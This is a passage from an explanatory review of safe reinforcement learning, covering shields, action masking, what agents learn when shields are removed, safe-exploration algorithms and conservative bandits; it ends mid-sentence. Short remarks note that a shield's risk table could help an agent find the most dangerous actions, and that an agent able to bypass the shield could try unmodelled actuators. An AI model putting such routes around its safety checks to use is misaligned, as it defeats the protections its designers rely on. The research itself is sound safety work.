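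Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding*, extend shields to options, which are behaviours that last several steps, such as driving to the next intersection. The designers write rules that give the probability that a single step is safe, based on the current sensor readings. A safety critic then learns the probability that a whole option is safe:

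P(safe | s, o) = E[ P(safe | s_0, a_0) · P(safe | s_1, a_1) · … ],

where o is the option, s is the state in which it starts, and the product runs over all its steps. An option with ten steps that are each 99% safe is about 90% safe.

The shield multiplies the agent's probability of choosing each option by the probability that the option is safe, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. If the agent is equally likely to choose two options that are 90% and 10% safe, the shield changes the split to 90:10, so the agent chooses the dangerous option less often but can still choose it.

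Ascari and colleagues tested this in a simulated city where the agent had a 30% chance of repeating its previous move at each step. Compared with a shield that evaluated single steps, the new shield reduced violations by 98% with a critic trained beforehand and by 75% with a critic that learned along the way. The new shield works without a complete model of the environment but can't guarantee zero violations.

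### What the guarantee assumes

The proof for the water tank guarantees that no choice by the learner can break the specification, provided the tank behaves as the abstraction says. If someone installed a stronger pump that delivers 3 litres per second, opening the valve at 93 litres could bring the level to 102, and the shield wouldn't adapt. In the formal construction, the agent wins if the environment departs from the abstraction, so the shield allows every action from then on. Könighofer and colleagues advise designers to define a fallback for states outside the safe region, such as braking or landing.

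A shield also needs to identify the current state correctly. If the tank's gauge shows 90 litres when the level is 97, the shield will allow the valve to open. In Pranger and Könighofer's software, the user writes a function that translates the agent's observations into a state of the model, and an error in that function would have the same effect. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding for POMDPs* extends shields to problems where the agent can observe only part of the state. Computing a shield for these problems is much harder, and in the worst case the running time grows exponentially with the size of the problem.

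The model must also include every action that can affect safety. The tank's model has one inlet valve. If the agent could also open a second inlet of the same size, the inflow could reach 4 litres per second, and three seconds would be enough to overflow a tank at 93 litres. If the agent could control the heater, the shield would still keep the water level within its limits, but it couldn't stop the agent from overheating the water without a model of the heater and a rule about temperature. Alshiekh and colleagues also tested a shield on a submarine video game. Its rules covered when to surface but not collisions, so the shield didn't protect against collisions.

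### Who has to know about the danger

The designers of a shielded agent need to know about the danger before the agent starts, but the agent may never learn about it. The people who build the tank's shield know the range of flows, and the solved game contains every dangerous combination of water level and valve timing, so the agent only has to learn about energy use. Alshiekh and colleagues call the need for this prior model the main downside of shielding, but argue that it is unavoidable because there is otherwise no way to know which actions to allow. Writing the model is still the main practical obstacle. Pranger and Könighofer's software automates most of the other work, but users must write their own model unless they use one of the included grid worlds.

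The designers can learn part of the model from data. For Pac-Man, Jansen and colleagues built their model of the ghosts by observing them in small mazes. In Goodall and Belardinelli's system, Gaussian processes learn from the agent's real experience, and the agent then practises inside this learned model without the shield, where it can try actions that the shield would block in reality. The model has no direct data on those actions, so its predictions for them are extrapolations.

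An agent can also learn from the shield itself. If "open" disappears from the tank agent's list whenever the level is above 93 litres, the agent can work out where the limit is, but not that the tank would overflow. An agent that receives penalties learns to rate the blocked actions as bad, again without being able to predict what they would do. It would learn more from the shield's own data. Pranger and Könighofer's software stores a table of the risk of every action in every state of the model. Like a cost critic, this table could help an agent pick the most dangerous actions. Designers who rely on the agent's ignorance would have to keep it from reading the table.

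The table has no entry for an actuator that the designers left out of the model. If the agent can only choose actions from the shield's list, it can't use that actuator. But if it can send the actuator commands that bypass the shield, it can explore what the actuator does by trial and error, with no protection against accidents.

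## What does an agent know about actions it was never allowed to take?

Researchers can test what an agent knows about forbidden actions by blocking some of its actions during training and then removing the block. In many of these experiments, the agent starts choosing the previously blocked actions, and in some it does worse than an agent that never had a block. It hasn't learned what those actions lead to, so it hasn't learned to avoid them.

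### Why a blocked action keeps its score

In a softmax policy, each action's probability is proportional to e^score, and the scores usually come from a neural network. A mask replaces the scores of forbidden actions with a huge negative number, so their probabilities are practically zero. *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Huang and Ontañón, 2020) works out how this affects learning in an example with four actions.

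All four scores start at 1, so each action has a probability of 0.25. The agent takes action 1 and gets a reward of 1. A policy gradient method, which makes rewarded actions more probable, then changes the scores in proportion to

(0.75, −0.25, −0.25, −0.25).

If a mask forbids action 3, the other three actions have a probability of one third each, and the same reward produces

(0.67, −0.33, 0, −0.33).

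The third number is zero because the agent's choice no longer depends on the score of action 3, so that score stays at 1 however long training lasts. With a step size of 1, the scores after this update are about 1.67, 0.67, 1 and 0.67. If someone now removes the mask, the agent picks action 3 with probability 23% and actions 2 and 4 with probability 16% each. It prefers the forbidden action to these two only because training lowered their scores and left the score of action 3 unchanged.

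The same thing would happen on the hoist. Suppose a mask forbids settings 9 and 10, all scores start at 0, and the agent learns to choose setting 8 on 99% of lifts. The changes to the allowed scores always add up to zero, so the average allowed score stays at 0. If settings 1 to 7 end up with equal scores, each scores about −0.8 and setting 8 scores about 5.7, while 9 and 10 are still at 0. If the mask were then removed, the agent would choose 9 or 10 on about 0.6% of lifts, which gives it a 28% chance of dropping at least one load in 50 lifts.

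In these examples, each score is a separate number, but a network's shared features let training in one situation shift the scores in another. Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms*, measured this in Craftax, a game with 43 actions. One of them, "descend", works only on a staircase. When agents trained without a mask, trying to descend elsewhere lowered the action's score, and because of the shared features, the score also fell for staircases the agents hadn't reached yet. The probability of descending on a staircase fell from 1 in 43 to less than 1 in 10,000 within 50 million frames.

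A mask prevented this drop, but it also gave the network no training signal to distinguish places where "descend" was allowed from places where it wasn't. The network's features for the two kinds of place had a correlation of about 0.8. A high score learned on staircases can therefore carry over to places where the mask blocks the action, so a blocked action's score can change, but never in response to the action's effects there.

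### Removing a mask in a strategy game

Huang and Ontañón trained agents to harvest resources in μRTS, a small real-time strategy game. At each step the agent picks a square on the map and gives a command to the unit on it. Usually only two squares hold a unit that the agent can command, so a random pick on the largest map is valid about once in 290 tries. During training, a mask ruled out the invalid squares, and the trained agents then played without it.

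| Map size | Return with the mask | Return without it | Picks of an invalid square per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 40 | 33.5 | 64 |
| 10 × 10 | 40 | 25.9 | 129 |
| 16 × 16 | 40 | 17.3 | 165 |
| 24 × 24 | 40 | 17.4 | 150 |

A game lasts at most 200 steps, so the agent wasted about three quarters of its turns on the largest map. It still picked valid squares roughly 70 times as often as it would have by chance, because rewards had raised the scores of the useful squares, even though nothing had lowered the scores of the others. An invalid pick only wasted a turn, so these results show a loss of skill but provide little evidence about harm.

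An agent can also lose all of its performance when the mask is removed. In Craftax, the strongest agent that Zabounidis and colleagues trained with a mask alone scored 45.6 with the mask and −0.9 without it. They count both useless actions and catastrophic ones, such as walking into lava, as invalid.

### Removing a shield in Snake

*Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues, 2022) tests shields in a two-player version of Snake, where mistakes have worse consequences. A player wins by eating all its apples first or by making the other snake crash. The rewards encouraged the agent to cut off its opponent, which meant taking risks. The shield blocked any move whose risk of collision over the next few steps exceeded a set limit. Some agents also received a 100-point penalty for each blocked move. Each trained agent then played 1,000 games without a shield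 and 1,000 with a strict one.

| Training | Wins without a shield | Wins with a shield |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 870 | 913 |
| Shield (1% risk limit) | 698 | 906 |
| Shield (1% limit) and penalties | 776 | 919 |
| Shield (50% limit) and penalties | 741 | 925 |

The agent that trained without a shield had lost many games to collisions, and it played best of the four when tested without one. The agent that trained with a shield but no penalties had never lost points for a collision, so it could rate a dangerous move as highly as a safe one. All four agents did about equally well with the shield on, so testing them only that way would not have revealed the difference.

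### When agents come to depend on a shield

In *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) trained 880 agents to balance a pendulum or dock a spacecraft, most of them with a shield that overrode unsafe commands. They tested each agent with the shield on and off, and found that agents sometimes, but not always, came to depend on it.

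In one set of experiments, agents docking in two dimensions succeeded 92% of the time with the monitor and 34% without it. Agents that also received a small penalty for each override succeeded 73% of the time with the monitor and 46% without it. In three dimensions, the penalised agents succeeded slightly more often without the monitor (92%) than with it (89%). Even with identical training settings, whether an agent became dependent on the monitor varied with the random numbers used in training.

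The pendulum agents succeeded every time with or without the monitor, probably because their reward was highest with the pendulum upright, far from the angle the monitor guarded against. An agent that is good at this task has little reason to go near that angle, so it doesn't need to know it's dangerous. The hoist's reward, by contrast, keeps rising up to the dangerous settings.

### Removing the shield gradually

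How designers remove a shield also matters. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Junges and colleagues, 2022) used six small grid tasks, such as escaping from a faster robot, in which the agent sees only part of its surroundings. Some agents trained with a shield for 1,000 episodes, then lost it all at once. For others, the shield acted with a probability that fell gradually from 1 to 0. All the agents kept learning as they lost the shield. The table gives the average number of episodes with a safety violation.

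| Shield | Violations during training (5,000 episodes) | Violations after training |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Removed suddenly | 1,867 | 502 |
| Removed gradually | 27 | 5 |
| Always on | 0 | 0 |

When the shield was removed suddenly, agents broke the safety rule in nearly half of the remaining training episodes. Unlike the agents in Snake, they still ended up safer than agents that had never had a shield. One difference is that they could learn from their mistakes after the removal. The shield had also helped them find the goal. In a maze full of traps, an agent moving at random crashed after about 12 steps without a shield, but with one it survived to reach the exit after about 47. An agent that has a good route to the exit has less reason to try dangerous moves.

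Gradually removing the shield probably works so well because only a few of the choices it used to block get through at first. The agent can learn about the danger from their results while the shield still stops most of the others, though this means committing a few real violations.

### Recent results with robots

Robot designers often want to drop the safety filter after training because running it takes time. For a team of 20 robots, one filter needed 16.9 milliseconds per decision, about a third of the time available. Two recent studies tested what happens without a safety filter.

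In *CBF-RL*, Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated robot to reach a goal without hitting obstacles. Their filter uses a control barrier function h, which here is the distance to the nearest obstacle or wall. The filter changes the robot's chosen velocity as little as possible while ensuring that h falls at a rate of at most αh, where α is a constant. The closer the robot gets to an obstacle, the more slowly it may approach. In 1,000 random test environments, an agent trained with only the filter succeeded 98.8% of the time with it and 38.7% without it. As in Snake, the agent trained with protection did worse without it than an agent that had never had it, which succeeded 51.4% of the time.

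The drop was even larger in *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* (Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin, 2026), where teams of robots had to avoid obstacles and each other. Agents trained with a filter using soft actor-critic, a common learning method, collided in 98% of episodes when run without the filter. Gadipudi and colleagues give two reasons.

One problem is that the filter turns many different unsafe actions into the same safe action, so they all earn the same reward. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (2025) calls this "action aliasing". The hoist agent that learned to value setting 10 as highly as setting 8 had the same problem.

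The other reason is that the filter keeps the robots out of near-collisions, so the agent gets no practice in them. Without the filter, a small error can put the agent in a situation it has never seen, where it may choose poorly even among familiar actions. Some of the collisions may therefore come from unfamiliar situations rather than ignorance of the blocked actions.

### What kind of ignorance a block preserves

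Blocking kept many of these agents ignorant, in that their estimates for blocked actions didn't reflect what the actions do. But the experiments tested how the agents valued actions and how well they performed them, not whether they could predict the consequences. The agents used model-free methods, which don't train an agent to predict consequences even for allowed actions. An agent with a world model might infer what a blocked action does from its experience with allowed ones.

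These results are discouraging for designers who want to use ignorance as a safeguard. In Snake and in Yang and colleagues' navigation task, agents trained with protection did worse on their own than agents that had learned from real collisions. An agent also loses its ignorance if it keeps learning without the block, as happened in the grid tasks.

Dependence on the shield matters much less if the shield stays on, as Alshiekh and colleagues advised and the Snake study concluded. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* proves that keeping the filter on need not reduce performance more than the safety rule itself does, provided the filter prevents every violation and restricts the agent no more than necessary. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) uses the same filter in training and deployment so that robots learn strategies that rarely trigger it. Such an agent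 is only as safe as its filter and may be unable to avoid danger if the filter fails.

### Teaching the agent what the shield knows

Penalties for blocked choices, like the −1 for requesting setting 10 on the hoist, give the agent some of the information about danger in the designers' model, which the shield contains. *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) describes both fixed penalties and penalties that grow with the size of the correction.

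The Snake agents received a fixed penalty, which helped but didn't close the gap. Könighofer and colleagues suggest that the penalty came too early. It applied to moves that might lead to a collision some steps later, while an agent without a shield lost points when it crashed. An agent can also learn from these penalties only about the dangers that its shield blocks. In a version of the game with more cautious rewards, penalties from the strict shield clearly reduced collisions after the shield was removed. Penalties from the loose shield, which blocked only moves with a risk above 50%, made little difference.

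Yang and colleagues used a graded penalty. At each step, they added a multiple of

min(∇h · v + αh, 0) + exp(−‖v − v_safe‖² / σ²) − 1

to the reward, where v is the velocity the agent chose, v_safe is the filter's corrected version, and σ is a constant. The first part is negative when the robot would approach an obstacle too fast, and it grows with the excess speed. The rest is zero if the filter changes nothing and approaches −1 for large corrections. Two unsafe choices that lead to the same corrected velocity now earn different rewards, which removes the aliasing. An agent trained with both the filter and the penalty succeeded 92.7% of the time without the filter. An agent trained with the penalty alone reached 91.9%, so most of the knowledge came from the penalty. The filter's main contribution was to prevent collisions during training.

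Penalties have limits, however. On the three larger μRTS maps, Huang and Ontañón found that agents trained with penalties but no mask averaged a return of 1 or less. Most learned to avoid invalid squares almost perfectly but learned hardly anything else. In Gadipudi and colleagues' tests, robots trained with Yang and colleagues' method collided in up to 67% of episodes without the filter.

Gadipudi and colleagues instead had the agent copy the filter. They generated artificial situations in which robots were about to collide, so no robot had to enter one. They then computed the filter's response to each situation and trained the policy to give the same response. The policy also learned its task only from actions the filter had let through or corrected, which avoids aliasing. When tested without the filter, policies that used only local sensing had no collisions in 1,800 episodes.

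They also proved that small copying errors don't build up in robots that control their velocity directly. If a policy exceeds the filter's speed limit by at most ν at every step, the robot can go at most ν/α past the edge of the safe region, no matter how long it runs. With α at 2 per second and an excess of 0.1 metres per second, that maximum is 5 centimetres.

Zabounidis and colleagues trained the network both to play the game and to predict which actions the mask would allow. Its predictions were 99% accurate. When those predictions replaced the real mask in Craftax, the strongest agent scored 43.2, about the same as an agent trained without a mask.

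All these methods make an agent safer when its shield is removed by teaching it something about the forbidden actions. A learned mask could help an agent find harmful actions, as could a cost critic or a shield's table of risks, although the mask doesn't record what those actions do.

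## How far can an agent explore outward from actions known to be safe?

Outward exploration requires less advance knowledge of the dangers than a shield, because designers have to vouch for only a small set of safe actions. The agent tries an action from this set, measures how close it came to harm, and uses that measurement to certify similar actions as safe, which adds them to the set. By repeating this process, the agent can reach any action that a chain of such steps connects to the original set, and most of these methods try to reach all of them.

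### What the agent must know at the start

*Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2016) calls safe exploration "hopeless" unless the agent starts somewhere safe, because its first action could be catastrophic. Similar actions must also be about equally dangerous, or the agent could learn nothing about a lift at setting 6 from a safe lift at setting 5.

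*On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* proves that regularity is necessary. A safe set can grow only if data from inside it reduce uncertainty about what happens outside, which requires some assumption of continuity. The paper describes safe exploration as a cycle in which a better world-model lets the agent certify a larger safe set, which then supplies data to improve the model, until neither can improve further.

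The agent also needs measurements that worsen as it approaches danger. Suppose the hoist reported only +1 for a good lift and −1 for a dropped load. The signal falls by 2 between settings 8 and 9, so the agent has to allow for a fall of 2 between any two neighbouring settings. After measuring +1 at setting 2, it still can't rule out −1 at setting 3, so it never leaves its starting settings. The safety margin gives the agent some warning because it falls by 1 per setting.

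Prior knowledge can also come from a simulator. In *Learning to explore when mistakes are not allowed*, Pecqueux-Guézénec, Doncieux and Perrin-Gilbert (2025) trained a safety policy in simulation, where the agent could start from any state. The safety policy then took over whenever a second policy, which was learning to reach goals, seemed about to make a mistake. This works if the physics is the same everywhere, so that keeping one's balance takes the same skill in a new place as in an old one. The agent made between 0 and 27 mistakes per training run on a task with a pole balanced on a cart, and between 0 and 7 on a drone task. Most of the variation came from the pretraining. One safety policy for the cart allowed no mistakes in three runs, while the worst allowed more than 25. The protected agent reached about 70% of its goals on the cart task, compared with 98% for an unprotected one.

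### Estimating the danger of an untried action

A function is Lipschitz continuous with constant L if its values at two points never differ by more than L times the distance between them. L is a limit on how fast the function can change. If q(a) is the safety margin at setting a, a reading there guarantees that any other setting a′ has a margin of at least

q(a) − L · |a − a′|.

The agent certifies a′ if this number is zero or more.

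Real readings are noisy, so many methods also use a Gaussian process, which treats the unknown function as random. A kernel, chosen by the designers, sets how strongly the values at any two points are correlated. Each measurement reduces the uncertainty at its own point and, to a lesser extent, at the points correlated with it. For every point, the Gaussian process gives a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, and the agent assumes that the true value lies in the confidence interval

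μ ± √β · σ,

where β sets the level of caution.

Suppose the agent starts by expecting a margin of 0 at every setting, with a standard deviation of 10, and then gets an exact reading of 6 at one setting. If the margin at a second setting has a correlation of ρ with the first, its mean becomes 6ρ and its standard deviation becomes 10√(1 − ρ²). When ρ is 0.99, an interval of two standard deviations either side of the mean runs from about 3.1 to 8.8, so the agent can certify the second setting. When ρ is 0.9, the interval runs from about −3.3 to 14.1, so the agent can't certify it.

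### SafeMDP step by step

The algorithm that Turchetta and colleagues proposed in 2016, SafeMDP, is for agents that have to travel from state to state. The agent knows where each action leads but not which states are safe. At each state it visits, it can take a noisy measurement of a safety value, which must stay above a threshold. Each round has four steps:

1. **Certify.** Find the states whose safety value is above the threshold with high probability, using the lower ends of the confidence intervals and the Lipschitz constant.
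2. **Check the way in and out.** Keep only the states that the agent can reach in one step from its current safe set, and from which it can get back to that set through certified states.
3. **Choose a state to measure.** Look for expanders, which are safe states where a high reading could certify something new. Pick the expander with the widest confidence interval.
4. **Measure and expand.** Travel there by the shortest safe path, take a measurement and update the Gaussian process.

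The agent stops when no expanders are left or when it knows every expander's value to within a chosen accuracy ε.

The hoist agent can choose any setting at any time, and the hoist still works after every safe lift, so the second step changes nothing. Suppose that readings are exact, that the agent starts with settings 1 and 2, and that it assumes a Lipschitz constant of 2. The reading of 6 at setting 2 certifies every setting up to three steps away, because 6 − 2 · 3 = 0, so the safe set grows to 5. The agent can infer only that the margin at setting 5 is between 0 and 12. This is the widest interval in the set, so the agent lifts at 5 next. The reading there is 3, which certifies setting 6, and the reading of 2 at setting 6 certifies setting 7. The reading at setting 7 is 1, and 1 − 2 is negative, so the agent can't certify setting 8 and stops, although 8 is safe.

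The agent stops too early because the margin really changes by only 1 per setting. The table shows what happens with other assumed constants.

| Assumed L | Highest certified setting after each round | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 | Certifies 9 and 10, which drop the load |
| 1 | 8 | Finds exactly the safe settings |
| 2 | 5, 6, 7 | Misses 8 |
| 3 | 4, 5, 6 | Misses 7 and 8 |
| 7 | 2 | Never expands |

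An agent that assumes too high a constant L misses some useful settings, but it can lose the load if L is too low. With L at 0.5, the agent certifies setting 10 as safe from a single reading at setting 2, and it expects setting 10 to give the highest reward.

### How much of the safe region the agent finds

Suppose the agent could measure the safety value everywhere in its safe set to within ε, and repeated the first two steps until the set stopped growing. The result is the closure of the starting set S₀, written R̄_ε(S₀). With perfect measurements it would be R̄₀(S₀), which is at least as large. Turchetta and colleagues proved that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the SafeMDP agent never visits an unsafe state and that after a finite number of measurements its safe set Ŝ satisfies

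R̄_ε(S₀) ⊆ Ŝ ⊆ R̄₀(S₀).

The agent therefore finds everything in the smaller closure and certifies nothing outside the larger one. On the hoist, with L = 2 and ε = 0.5, the smaller closure contains settings 1 to 6 and the larger one contains settings 1 to 7. The agent is almost certain to reach setting 6, may or may not reach 7, and won't certify 8.

The proof requires very wide confidence intervals. It sets

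β = 2B + 300 · γ · log³(t/δ),

where t is the number of measurements, B limits how rough the safety function can be, and γ is the most information that t measurements could provide. After 100 measurements, with δ at 0.05 and γ at only 1, the interval extends more than 360 standard deviations on each side of the mean. An agent with intervals that wide would hardly ever certify anything new, so experiments use a small, fixed β instead.

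Turchetta and colleagues tested SafeMDP on a simulated rover, using real elevation data from a 120 by 70 metre area of Mars. The rover can climb slopes of up to 30°, but the agent had to stay below 25° as a safety margin. It started on fairly flat ground, with a hill it couldn't climb on one side and, on another, a crater it couldn't get out of. In 525 rounds, it explored over 80% of the safely reachable area without attempting an unsafe move.

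Agents that lacked part of the method did much worse. One obeyed the slope limit but didn't check for a way back, and it soon got stuck. Another ignored the slope limit, crossed the edge of the crater and attempted an unsafe move. A third followed both rules but didn't look for expanders. It stayed safe but covered only a small part of the area in the same number of rounds.

The theorem doesn't cover this run, because Turchetta and colleagues chose a fixed β to keep each round safe, not the whole run. They also had to tune the Gaussian process to the terrain to get both safety and good exploration.

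### Exploring only what the task needs

SafeMDP maps everything it can reach safely, even if the task needs only a small part of it. *Safe Exploration for Interactive Machine Learning* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2019) introduced a more selective algorithm, GoOSE, as an add-on for a learner that has no safety rules of its own. The learner proposes an action, and GoOSE allows it if it is already in the safe set. Otherwise, GoOSE takes safe measurements to help determine whether the action is safe. If GoOSE can't certify the action, it rules that action out and the learner proposes another.

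GoOSE keeps two sets of actions. The pessimistic set contains the actions that are safe even if every safety value is at the bottom of its confidence interval, and the agent can take only these. The optimistic set contains the actions that could still turn out to be safe, and the learner can propose only these.

In 64 route-finding problems on maps of Mars, GoOSE needed 30% as many measurements as SafeMDP to find a first safe path. Its travel cost was 12.7% of SafeMDP's, and its computing time per round was 37.8%. On artificial maps, GoOSE needed about 40% as many measurements. An older goal-directed method, SEO, had a travel cost of 0.7% of SafeMDP's on the Mars maps. But SEO took about five times as long as SafeMDP to compute each round, and it isn't guaranteed to find a safe path if one exists.

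How much GoOSE leaves unexplored depends on the task. If a job on the hoist needs only setting 4, the reading at setting 2 is enough to certify setting 4, and the agent never has to lift at 5 or above. If the job is to earn as much reward as possible, the learner proposes setting 10 first. GoOSE then explores up to setting 7 before it rules out 8, 9 and 10, so the agent explores as far as it would with SafeMDP. The worst-case guarantee for GoOSE therefore allows for exploring the whole closure.

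Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Guaranteed Exploration for Non-linear Systems*, define full exploration and goal-directed exploration as separate objectives, and extend the guarantees to systems with more realistic motion, such as cars. They also prove that the agent can measure at any safe place where the uncertainty is at least ε, instead of always going to the most uncertain one. This suits a vehicle, which can't jump across the map.

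Murali, Deka and Baumann (2026), in *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning*, kept the approach of exploring first and maximising reward afterwards, but replaced the Gaussian process with a weighted average of nearby readings. The time to process a new reading then stays constant, whereas for a Gaussian process it grows with the cube of the number of readings. On artificial grids and Martian terrain, their agent found nearly three times as many safe states as a Gaussian process method, with no violations. However, averaging over a radius λ adds Lλ to the margin of error, an amount that more data can't remove.

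### Goals in an unpredictable environment

SafeMDP and GoOSE assume that an action taken from a given state always leads to the same place. *Safe Stochastic Explorer* (Shinde, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) extends GoOSE to robots that may skid. Before the robot heads for a new state, every place it might end up must be safe and have a way back that no series of skids can cut off.

A robot using the method ran 80 trials on eight maps with dangerous areas. It moved as intended only 35% of the time and otherwise slid diagonally, but it reached its goal in every trial without breaking the safety limit. A version of GoOSE that could check its next intended state and replan reached the goal in 35% of trials and broke the safety limit in the other 65%.

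The same approach lets a robot push objects whose weight and balance it doesn't know. The safety value here depends mainly on how far an object tips. In 55 simulated trials, a robot arm had to get past rows of identical-looking containers without tipping any of them too far. The more cautious of two versions succeeded in 76% of trials and had no violations, while the less cautious one succeeded in 82% and had violations in 4%. A version that ignored randomness succeeded in 36% and had violations in 51%. Shinde and colleagues also showed that a real arm could push its way between weighted crisp cans without knocking them over.

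### Exploring to improve the world-model

The agents described so far start out knowing where their actions lead, or at least how likely each outcome is. They mainly learn whether an action is safe. *ACTSAFE* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) deals with agents that don't know what their actions do. Its algorithm, ActSafe, builds a world-model and estimates how uncertain that model is. Its safe set contains whole policies instead of single states or actions.

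ActSafe has two stages. In the first, the agent ignores the task and picks the safe policy it expects to reach the situations where its world-model is most uncertain. A policy counts as safe if its expected cost stays within the budget under every model that still fits the data. Each episode improves the world-model, which lets the agent certify more policies as safe. In the second stage, the agent uses what it has learned to pursue reward. As and colleagues proved that, with high probability, every episode stays within budget. After enough episodes, the agent's reward is also within ε of the best that any policy in the reachable safe set can earn.

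In one test, an agent had to swing a pendulum upright. It first explored for ten episodes without reward. It then received the reward function and used its world model to plan the swing, without further training. It performed well and had incurred no safety penalty while exploring. Two less cautious agents, one of which used only the model's average prediction, broke the safety limit while learning but earned more reward in the end.

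ActSafe replaces the Gaussian process with neural networks for robots that learn from camera images. A network with random starting weights can't usefully predict what is safe, so As and colleagues gave every agent 200,000 steps of practice, less than 5% of all the data, in which safety violations carried no penalty. ActSafe then had far fewer violations than CPO and two other methods, although one of these, LAMBDA, earned slightly more reward. In three navigation tasks where the agent got a reward only at the goal, ActSafe did much better than an agent that sought reward from the start. It exceeded the limit on safety violations once in these tasks.

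Of the three approaches, ActSafe does the most to broaden an agent's knowledge of its actuators. SafeMDP explores states that could enlarge the safe set, and GoOSE explores whatever the task requires. An ActSafe agent seeks out the effects it is worst at predicting, and the pendulum test shows that it can later use what it learned about them for a task it didn't have while exploring.

### The closure as a limit on discovery

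The closure limits which actions an agent tries, and it leaves out some safe ones, like setting 8 on the hoist. Other safe actions may lie beyond a dangerous region that the agent can't cross. If the crater on Mars has a flat floor, the rover could drive on it safely, but SafeMDP would never send it there. Inside the closure, most of these methods are designed to learn as much as possible, which is the opposite of stunting.

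An agent that has explored all of its closure can also become very capable there. The theorem that broad skill requires a world-model assumes that the agent can get from every state to every other. SafeMDP keeps to a set of states where this is true, because the agent must always have a way back. If an agent became good at pursuing long sequences of goals in such a set, it would also have an accurate world-model of the set. It may also know something about actions outside the set by extrapolating from its readings.

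Designers can enlarge the closure by vouching for more starting actions, installing more accurate sensors or assuming a lower Lipschitz constant. In one version of the method by Shinde and colleagues, the algorithm loosens its safety test when the robot runs out of places to explore, shrinking the confidence intervals by 1% at a time until they extend 1.45 standard deviations from the mean. At that point, a state that only just qualifies as safe has about a 7% chance of being unsafe, even if the Gaussian process is accurate. In a version with continuous movement, this raised the success rate on the maps with dangerous areas from 70% to 88%, but also raised violations from 7% to 10%.

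## Can caution about the unfamiliar hold an agent to what has been done before?

Some safe exploration methods start from a policy with a good record, such as an operator's usual routine, and make the agent cautious about departing from it. The simplest limit how much reward the agent can lose by experimenting. Others make the agent avoid anything that hasn't been done before, which comes closer to controlling what it tries.

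### Paying for experiments

Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, imagine a company that wants to test new versions of its website but can't afford to lose more than 10% of its revenue at any point. The usual website is the baseline, an action whose average reward μ₀ the company knows. After every round t, the expected rewards of all the actions chosen so far must add up to at least

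(1 − α) · μ₀ · t,

where α is the share the company can afford to lose. Anything above this minimum is a surplus that the learner can spend on experiments. Each baseline round earns μ₀ and raises the minimum by (1 − α)μ₀, so it adds αμ₀ to the surplus. A trial that earns nothing uses up (1 − α)μ₀. With α at 0.1, nine baseline rounds pay for one worthless trial.

Wu and colleagues' algorithm, Conservative UCB, repeats four steps:

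1. Compute a confidence interval for the average reward of every action.
2. Pick the action with the highest upper end.
3. Work out the surplus that would remain after taking it, using the lower ends of the intervals.
4. Take the action if the surplus stays at zero or above. Otherwise, use the baseline.

Suppose the hoist's baseline is setting 5, a dropped load earns 0, and someone repairs the hoist after each failure. Nine lifts at 5 build a surplus of 4.5, so the agent can try setting 10. The load falls and the surplus returns to zero. After nine more lifts at 5, the agent can try setting 9, which also drops the load. The agent has dropped two loads in 20 lifts without breaking its limit.

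With high probability, Conservative UCB meets the limit in every round. The extra reward it loses by doing so is roughly proportional to 1/α and hardly grows with the number of rounds. Wu and colleagues proved that no algorithm can do much better in the worst case. The limit therefore slows early experiments but doesn't prevent them, and an agent that keeps learning can still try every setting that looks promising.

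### When a loss can't be recovered

The surplus protects against lost reward, which the agent can earn back. If nobody repairs the hoist, the surplus still appears large enough to cover the first trial at setting 10. After ten lifts the agent has earned 45, exactly the minimum. One round later the minimum is 49.5, and the agent can never reach it because a broken hoist earns nothing.

The limit also doesn't account for harm that the reward leaves out. If a lift at setting 10 earned a reward of 10 even when the load fell, as in the CMDP example, each dropped load would add 5.5 to the surplus and allow more experiments.

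Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, extended the method to agents whose actions change the state. They point out that an action can be safe for one step and still lead to a state where the agent can't meet the limit. Returning to the baseline policy may not help either, because it may earn much less from the new state than it would have from the old one.

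The CUCRL2 algorithm keeps a set of world-models that fit its data. It finds the policy that would earn the most in the most favourable of these models, then estimates that policy's reward in the least favourable one. The agent runs the policy for an episode if, by this cautious estimate, its reward would stay above the limit. Otherwise, it runs the baseline, which also supplies data for the models.

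The proof assumes the environment is ergodic, meaning the agent eventually gets from any state to any other whatever policy it follows. This rules out irreversible harm. Garcelon and colleagues left open whether a method for endless tasks could work without this assumption.

CUCRL2 was tested on a simulated warehouse that holds up to six items, where the agent decides how many to order each month. The baseline earned 0.565 per step on average, and the best policy earned 0.603. CUCRL2 never broke the limit. The same learner without the limit often broke it in the first 15,000 steps, especially when α was small, but it reached good performance sooner.

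Later methods tightened the limit and applied it to other kinds of feedback. An agent with a large surplus can have a very bad episode and still stay within the earlier limit, so *Near-optimal Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning under Episode-wise Constraints* (2023) limits the expected loss in each episode separately. *Conservative Dueling Bandits* (2026) covers learners that are told only which of two options someone prefers. In one set of simulations, its conservative learner never broke the limit, and its regret (the reward lost compared with always making the best choice) was 1.39 times that of an unrestricted learner. Always using the baseline led to 3.5 times the conservative learner's regret.

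### Choosing by the worst plausible model

An agent that must avoid irreversible harm needs to be cautious about what an action might do, even if it could afford the expected loss. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, designed an idealised agent of this kind. It starts with a set of possible world-models, each with a weight that represents how strongly the agent believes in it. After every step, the agent uses Bayes' rule to shift weight towards the models that predicted the outcome best. It then chooses its policy as follows:

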